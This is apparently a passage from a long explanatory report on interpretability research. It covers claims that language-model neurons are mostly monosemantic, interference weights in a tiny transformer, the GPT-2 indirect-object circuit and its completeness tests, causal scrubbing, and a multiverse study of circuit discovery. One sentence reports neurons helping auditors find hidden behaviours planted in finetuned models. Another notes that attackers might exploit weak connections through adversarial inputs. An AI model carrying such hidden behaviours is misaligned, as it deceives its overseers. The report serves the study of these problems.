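Saved copies of the model from different points in training provide better evidence. "Diy" should appear after "iy" and before "do it yourself", and a researcher can write down this order before looking. Cammarata has watched neurons grow this way and says the pattern holds in every case examined. The least legible neurons in the retrained original InceptionV1 also spread into neighbouring territory that Cammarata considers reasonable. To test how reliable these judgments are, someone could ask raters to tell real growth sequences from invented ones.

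### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits count poles, meaning the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. Cammarata contrasts the results with two low scores from 2023:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, 2023 | Median neuron's score on a scale of 0 to 14 | 0 |
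| OpenAI's automated project, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles not yet understood | About 2–4% |

The models, tools and definitions all changed between the two figures, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much cleaner networks have become. Counting each side of a neuron as a separate pole also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two sides are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on both sides.

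In a note on the 90% figure, Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. If weak activity counts, the neuron responds to several things, though they are related. Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely and, counting only strong activity, found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata doesn't consider a single score important, but included one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

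The measuring tool can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated text as well. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only the text before each token.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, although it is a narrower claim than saying that a neuron has one job. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It has one job if we count what it adds, but two if we count the subjects that activate it.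 An automatically generated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it would benefit if models turned out to be easy to understand. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The results may still be right, but Goodfire's commercial interest makes confirmation from other groups more valuable.

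Some support came from outside Goodfire before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Goodfire published its own technical results in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

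Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activity in the chosen experts' neurons on each run, which raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these roles into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

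AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will activate in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate strong activity token by token from the description | Recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered |
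| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activity than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a description such as "text about Colorado" could be enough to tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones, even if the neuron responded to all the mountain states. Testing similar passages that should not activate the neuron would expose the mistake, just as 37 + 58 exposed the wrong label for the "6 plus 9" feature.

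Simulation is a harder test because the description has to predict how active the neuron is at each token. If perfect predictions would undo 8 units of damage, a score of 73% means the simulated activity undid about 5.8. But the score applies only where the neuron is strongly active. The writing test shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but the neuron may also respond to things the description omits.

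Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. This matters because, in BERT, annotators had found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The three headline scores are not given relative to that baseline. Good scores would be evidence that neurons are special only if descriptions of random directions, written with the same effort, did clearly worse.

### More neurons in larger models

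The removal experiment covers one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated a version of it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These are the results for ordinary models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
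|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire's percentage is useful for comparing neurons with other units of analysis. But even if every neuron had a perfect label, a researcher who wants to read the computation behind one token might have to go through hundreds of thousands of them.

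Goodfire's 7.8% figure also left out the shared expert, a part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

Neurons in experts may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on token identity.

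### A connection that only makes predictions worse

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, present evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that networks also contain misleading connections. They studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Interference weights are useless or harmful connections between interpretable parts of a model that exist only because those parts share the residual stream.

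Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Such connections arise because the residual stream is narrow. The model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections between input and output tokens. They all pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, and the two matrices that determine them together contain about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't adjust each connection separately. Strengthening a useful one also changes others.

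To find the connections that matter, Turner and colleagues measure helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove a connection. This is expensive, so they also estimate effectiveness, which is how much a connection changes the output, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var*p*(*a*)

Here *a* lists the connection's contributions to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the output probabilities *p*. If a connection adds *c* to one token's logit, the variance is *c*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that token's probability. When *c* is 1, the effectiveness is 0.125 for a token with probability 0.5, but only about 0.00005 for one with probability 0.0001. This is how the "utions" connection can be large but only about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN".

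Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the full set has about 331 million connections, so removing 85% still leaves about 50 million to interpret, even though the model is tiny. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. The researchers suspect that they are describing the model in the wrong units, and note that some of their transcoder features are polysemantic.

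None of this directly refutes the claim that neurons are clean. The "utions" connection runs from one token to another without passing through a neuron, and InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that transformers compress information in the residual stream, where the need is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This view offers a way to reconcile the findings, since Cammarata could be right about the neurons even if the weights between them contained many misleading connections. A researcher would need to test which connections matter before drawing a circuit from them.

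### Ordinary text and unusual text

The criticism reported in the press was less specific. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

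In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a more practical objection about the text used for testing, and asks for results on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description may work well on familiar text but fail in the situations that worry safety researchers. A description should also reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

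This objection also applies to the experiments that remove weak activity or ineffective connections, because the effect on average loss is weak evidence about the effect on rare inputs. An earlier note on the Transformer Circuits Thread mentions a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, an attacker could use connections that hardly matter on ordinary text.

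Neurons have already been useful in some safety work. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. These results don't depend on 90% of poles having a single function, because the researchers could choose the neurons that suited each task.

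### The test missing in 2020

*Zoom In* had a single example of the circuit and a striking picture, and its authors did not test whether anything read the hidden signal. They could have started with the network's weights. If *u*ᵢ is the amount the car neuron adds to dog neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight from that neuron to a later one, the later neuron receives a total of

Σ *u*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

A large total would have identified a candidate, and ablating the dog neurons' share of the car signal would have shown whether the candidate depended on it. Without a candidate, the researchers had evidence that the car signal spread to the dog neurons, but not that the network stored it there. The dog pictures were also weak evidence by the standard Olah later proposed, because the visualisation algorithm could have produced them.

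Cammarata's reading of the car circuit has now been tested this way, but by Cammarata's own team and again on only one circuit. The new labels also rely partly on visualisations whose settings the team adjusted. For neuron 4e:55, a stronger test would use photographs collected by someone who doesn't know the proposed label, including round-faced cats and objects with V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. If the V-shape label is right, the neuron should respond weakly to the first group and strongly to the second.

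The descriptions in Goodfire's later paper have undergone more demanding tests than the 90% figure, which still depends on judgments about what belongs together. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check that figure. If the study included random directions without telling the raters, it would show how often they find one main job in a direction that isn't a neuron.

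## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and three tests of completeness

*Zoom In* presented the car circuit without testing whether later neurons use the signal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presented a larger circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The paper included three tests of the circuit's quality and reported that the circuit failed the most demanding version of one of them. Other researchers have since corrected parts of the circuit and used it to try out new methods.

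### Tracing "Mary" back through the model

GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

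The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with a new technique, path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes what every later part of the model receives from a head. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets, such as the output or a later head, and holds the attention heads in between at their original values. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. The replacement activity came from prompts that use three different names and so have no single right answer.

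Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a direct effect on the output. Three heads, the name movers, attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name. To check the copying, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the same search, they found two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. They speculate that these negative name movers help the model avoid overconfidence.

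The next step back led to four heads that read from the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first one. Earlier heads detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" straight to the first. Others attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and depend on still earlier heads that record at "went" which word came before it.

The table lists the classes roughly in the order they were discovered. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

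| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
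| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Backup name movers | Heads 0 and 7 in layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 in layer 10; heads 2 and 9 in layer 11 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name, its position, or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in activity from prompts that changed one and kept the other. The resulting logit difference was approximately

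2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

where *p* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. For the name signal, *t* is 1 if correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if reversed. Reversing the name alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, but reversing the position alone lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The researchers could not say exactly what the position signal was. They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

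### How the backup heads came to light

Every class had several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. They removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main ones promoting "Mary". Part of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which now suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them, 10.7, began to promote it. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

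Of the eight new heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John" and one attends to the second. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary but say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. An abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website reports 28 heads in the circuit, two more than the final paper.

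### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, the researchers removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that contain three different names. They had first averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, but removing the heads that detect repetition then seemed to have little effect. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name had been repeated.

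Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the whole model and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the score when only the heads in the circuit work normally, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit without a set of heads *K*. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some *K* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

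Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph, which is the share of the graph's input that does not come from error nodes.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. In an invented model, head D detects the repeated name, head A copies the other name, and head B copies that name only if A is missing. A researcher who removes heads one at a time finds D and A but not B.

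| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit of D and A | Circuit of D, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 0.0 | B is not in this circuit | 0.0 |

The circuit of D and A is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing A leaves a gap of 2.5 between the circuit and the model. Adding B closes the gap. B also passes the minimality test, but only because the researcher may remove A first, since removing B from the intact circuit changes nothing.

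The real circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Checking every subset for completeness was impractical, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each whole class of heads, all of which gave small gaps. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up *K* by repeatedly drawing ten random heads from the circuit and removing the one that scores highest. In the main text, the score is the gap between circuit and model, but in the appendix's pseudocode it is the change in the circuit's own output.

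The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers knew from the gaps that the circuit was incomplete, but they could not interpret the sets, so they did not know what was missing. Since the search covered only a tiny fraction of the subsets, larger gaps may exist.

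They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three detector heads with less distinct attention patterns.

| Test | 26 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gaps with random subsets or whole classes removed | Small | Much larger |
| Gaps found by greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

A researcher who used only faithfulness would have chosen the smaller circuit. The larger one better predicted what happens when a class of heads is removed, but neither passed the greedy search test.

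Minimality was easier to satisfy. Removing induction head 5.5 after the other three induction heads lowered the score from 2.12 to 0.97. At the other extreme, removing either backup head 9.0 or 11.9 after the name movers and negative heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues accepted both backup heads as part of the circuit.

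### Where Wang and colleagues stopped

The researchers set no pass mark for any of the tests. They stopped with an account of how the main classes work together, published it with the failed greedy search, and wrote that they had left out some checks for lack of time. For example, they did not examine whether the weights of the duplicate token heads detect matching words and copy their positions.

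The circuit also leaves the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Every MLP stayed active during the three tests, so the circuit's 87% score does not mean that its 26 attention heads can do the task without the MLPs.

As a practical test, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to look for prompts that would make the model err. If GPT-2 finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the circuit detects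 duplicate names, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

### Making the test mechanical

Wang and colleagues' tests check which heads belong in the circuit, but not whether each head carries the information its label implies. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and all four co-authors worked, proposed a way to test both in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood wanted an automatic procedure to replace "grit and researcher judgment".

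The researcher first writes an explanation as a small diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The algorithm then works back from the output, replacing activity wherever the explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. If the S-inhibition heads carried only a position signal, for example, their activity from any prompt with the same position signal should work equally well. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive activity from a random input. The algorithm makes all these replacements in the same run and measures how much performance survives:

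(*L*random − *L*scrubbed) / (*L*random − *L*model)

Here *L* is the loss, so 100% means the replacements did not increase it. Redwood preferred activity from real inputs to zeros or averages, both of which remove the normal variation between inputs.

For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of performance, but a more specific explanation combining the two recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads recovered 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could match three tokens in a row and information could take additional routes.

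A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation. A diagram in which every part matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. The researcher has to decide how much performance to give up for a more specific account.

The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference in its original faithfulness test but did worse under scrubbing. With the MLPs unrestricted, the scrubbed model kept about 50%, and a stricter version kept 22%. Both results varied widely between prompts. Scrubbing restricts the paths between heads as well as the choice of heads, and substituting random activity is more disruptive here than substituting an average. These two differences probably explain much of the drop.

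Researchers still have to think of the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* names this as a clear limitation of a closely related method, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses might miss existing structure. Redwood acknowledges that causal scrubbing can pass a false explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one the model uses. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts that lower the model's performance, such as the negative name movers.

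The automated search in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) had the same problem. The IOI circuit it found had a logit difference of 3.62, higher than the whole model's, but lacked the negative name movers. Someone looking for the parts that produce the right answer might be satisfied with this circuit, but it would be a poor guide to how confident GPT-2 is.

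Causal scrubbing also did not specify how high an explanation had to score to be accepted. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both Redwood papers, wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. Shlegeris would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but could not say whether lower scores meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the method had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and recommended judging work on model internals by how well it performs on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of tiny models had often done well, including one for modular arithmetic.

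### Corrections to the circuit

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the position signal depends on the word "and". The paper trained SAEs on the output of GPT-2's attention layers and removed the features in layer 5 one at a time. Removing any one of three features notably affected the IOI task. These features seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

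The researchers then tested this idea without the SAEs. They took activity at the second "John" from prompts with different names and with filler text that changed the positions of the names and the distance between them. When the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against removing the activity. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The names stayed the same in this second test, so some of the 43% may come from the name signal.

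*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found features linked to "and" on this task. The original experiments could hardly have revealed them, because all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and". Wang and colleagues had shown that adding text at the start made no difference, which ruled out absolute position but was consistent with both remaining explanations.

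The list of heads has held up better than the list of connections between them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied prompts that repeat "Mary" as well as "John", much like those Wang and colleagues had used to make the model answer incorrectly. GPT-2 reused every component of the circuit, but the researchers had to add 10 connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) replicated the circuit in GPT-2 medium, although Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at that model had suggested something more complicated.

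Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined the connections with statistical tests. They compared the circuit with the model prompt by prompt, so that too high a score on one prompt could not cancel too low a score on another, as it can in the average *F*. The IOI circuit failed all three of their strict tests:

| Test | What an ideal circuit would do |
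|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the model on about half the prompts and lower on the rest |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind, when removed, that predicts the model's score |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as a randomly added one |

About 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't. The circuit was also significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Researchers can make this test easier or harder to pass by changing the size of the random circuits or the share of them that a circuit has to beat.

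Finding the main heads is now quick, although *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* showed that the heads a search finds depend on its settings. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the three name movers in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. It also calls head 10.7 a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classified it as a negative name mover. Head 10.7 begins to help when the name movers are missing, but its strongly negative score in the intact model fits the original label better. The search ranks heads by effect, and the researcher still has to work out what each one does.

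### Complete enough for a purpose

Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and say that few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They advise researchers to choose the behaviour, the test prompts and the criteria for success before applying a method, so that no one sees a score of 87% and only then decides that it is enough. But they acknowledge that their thresholds may have no theoretical basis and will need to be calibrated through experiments.

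One of their measures ties the criterion directly to a use, in this case repairing a model's errors:

P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

If 12 of 20 engineers fix an error when they have a circuit diagram and 9 of 20 fix it without one, the diagram's utility is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, regardless of its faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues' search for misleading prompts came close to such a test, but it had no comparison group searching without the circuit.

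The purpose of an explanation also determines which inputs it has to cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls an explanation approximately complete only for a particular behaviour and set of interventions. It warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. The extra connections for a repeated "Mary" are an example, because a researcher looking only at ordinary IOI prompts would have no reason to include them.

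The IOI circuit is already good enough for some purposes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses it to check a method that divides activations into meaningful parts. The check requires a place in the model where researchers already know what information is present. Just after layer 8, the heads that gather information about "John" have finished and the name movers have not yet used it. The check would still work if the circuit omitted a backup head in a later layer.

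Choosing which heads to remove demands more. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses the name movers, backup heads and negative name movers to test whether an estimate is good enough to guide an action. For prompt *i* and a set of removed heads *m*, it defines the effect as

*Y*ᵢ(*m*) = logit difference before removal − logit difference after removal

The benchmark evaluates predictions of the average effect separately from the choice of heads to remove, and it also evaluates that choice on individual prompts. It tests whether adding terms for pairs of heads improves the estimates, since one head's effect can depend on another. An engineer who wanted to weaken GPT-2's preference for "Mary" and judged each head only by its direct effect in the intact model would probably remove the three name movers, which would reduce the logit difference by only 5%.

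## One task analysed 15,840 ways

Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for the IOI task using one way of removing heads, one measure of success and one kind of corrupted prompt. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran automated circuit discovery on the same task in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, and found that the conclusions disagreed in nearly three-quarters of pairwise comparisons.

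Psychologists call this design a multiverse analysis, and they use it because researchers who don't disclose how many ways they could have analysed their data can make almost anything look significant. Mahale borrows it because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. A circuit is an obvious thing to submit, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst with the same software would have submitted an incompatible one.

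### Seven choices and their combinations

Mahale used AutoCircuit, a public library for finding and testing circuits. Its discovery methods estimate how much patching a single connection, or edge, between two parts of the model would change the output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail. The software scores every edge, and a threshold rule then determines how many to keep. The circuits in this study had between 10 and 10,000 edges.

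| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method for scoring edges | 7 |
| What replaces the removed activity | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt that supplies the replacement | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven replacement methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways to combine the second and third choices. The full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time because of an error in the library's code. Mahale didn't fix the error because the software was part of the test, so 15,840 analyses remained.

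No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these analyses (52.3%), so Mahale discarded them. This removed 78% of the analyses that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures what the model loses without the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%.

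Mahale pre-registered the study by publishing the analysis plan and the criteria for each outcome before the main run. Under the plan, the conclusions would count as unstable if more than 20% of pairs disagreed. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible result.

### From a circuit to a claim

Two circuits can differ by a few edges and still support the same conclusion, so Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a plain claim. In the main version, each claim describes the circuit's location (mostly in the early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many parts of the model it includes), which gives nine possible claims. Mahale did not use a language model to write them, because its inconsistency would have added to the variation between circuits.

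The flip rate *F* is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different claims. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n* the number that lead to a given claim, then

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)], summed over the claims

If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims, the sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so *F* = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. Half of the analyses support the most common claim, yet about 69% of pairs of analyses disagree. The highest possible flip rate depends on the number of claims. With nine claims and thousands of analyses, it is about 0.89, which occurs when the claims are equally common.

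The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and mostly in the early layers. The second most common, supported by 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mostly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit for an official filing only if at least 80% of the analyses support it, which is the loosest of three standards in the plan.

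Fixing one choice in advance still left most pairs in disagreement. With the metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs disagreed, and with any other single choice fixed, between 70% and 73% did. The random seed made almost no difference.

The claim rule is Mahale's own, and the flip rate depends on it. Moving the boundaries between the size categories kept the flip rate between 70% and 77%, but leaving size out of the claim lowered it to 57%. Mahale also wrote a separate set of claims, for the person affected by a decision, about which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest version, which has only two possible claims, 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

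### Small circuits inside large ones

Mahale found that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges that appeared in either one. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. A 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.1% with a 10,000-edge circuit, even if the larger one contains all ten edges. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4%.

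Circuit size also explains some of the disagreement over early and late layers. All 2,067 of the 10,000-edge circuits led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, must be the most common one. Each of these circuits contains nearly a third of the model's edges. A small circuit of late edges that copy the name could lie entirely within one of them, so both circuits could be correct even though their one-line summaries contradict each other.

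To address this problem, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size. This lowered the flip rate to 27%, a larger drop than from fixing any one of the seven choices. The flip rate hardly changed when the claim mentioned only the layers, so nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about where the circuit is. The 27% is still above the 20% mark, and it averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges never disagreed with others of the same size, while about 45% of equal-sized pairs of smaller circuits did.

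To see whether discovery does better than chance, Mahale generated random circuits with the same range of sizes. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits were less stable than the random ones, at 73% against 68%. With size held fixed, they were more stable, at 0.27 against 0.42. The comparison still depends on the size:

| Edges | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
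|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so the claim rule always produces the same claim from it. That stability is no evidence that the set captures anything about the task. Discovery clearly finds something at the small sizes, where random circuits can vary.

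The flip rate also doesn't measure how likely two real experts are to disagree. Each option comes from published code, but the grid weights every combination equally, including some that perhaps nobody would choose. Mahale calls the rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, but adding methods that agree with the majority would lower it. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it by publication.

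### What a faithfulness score measures

Mahale's finding that the metric has a large effect fits earlier work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who created AutoCircuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. It then tested how much such differences matter, starting with the IOI circuit and its reported faithfulness of 87%.

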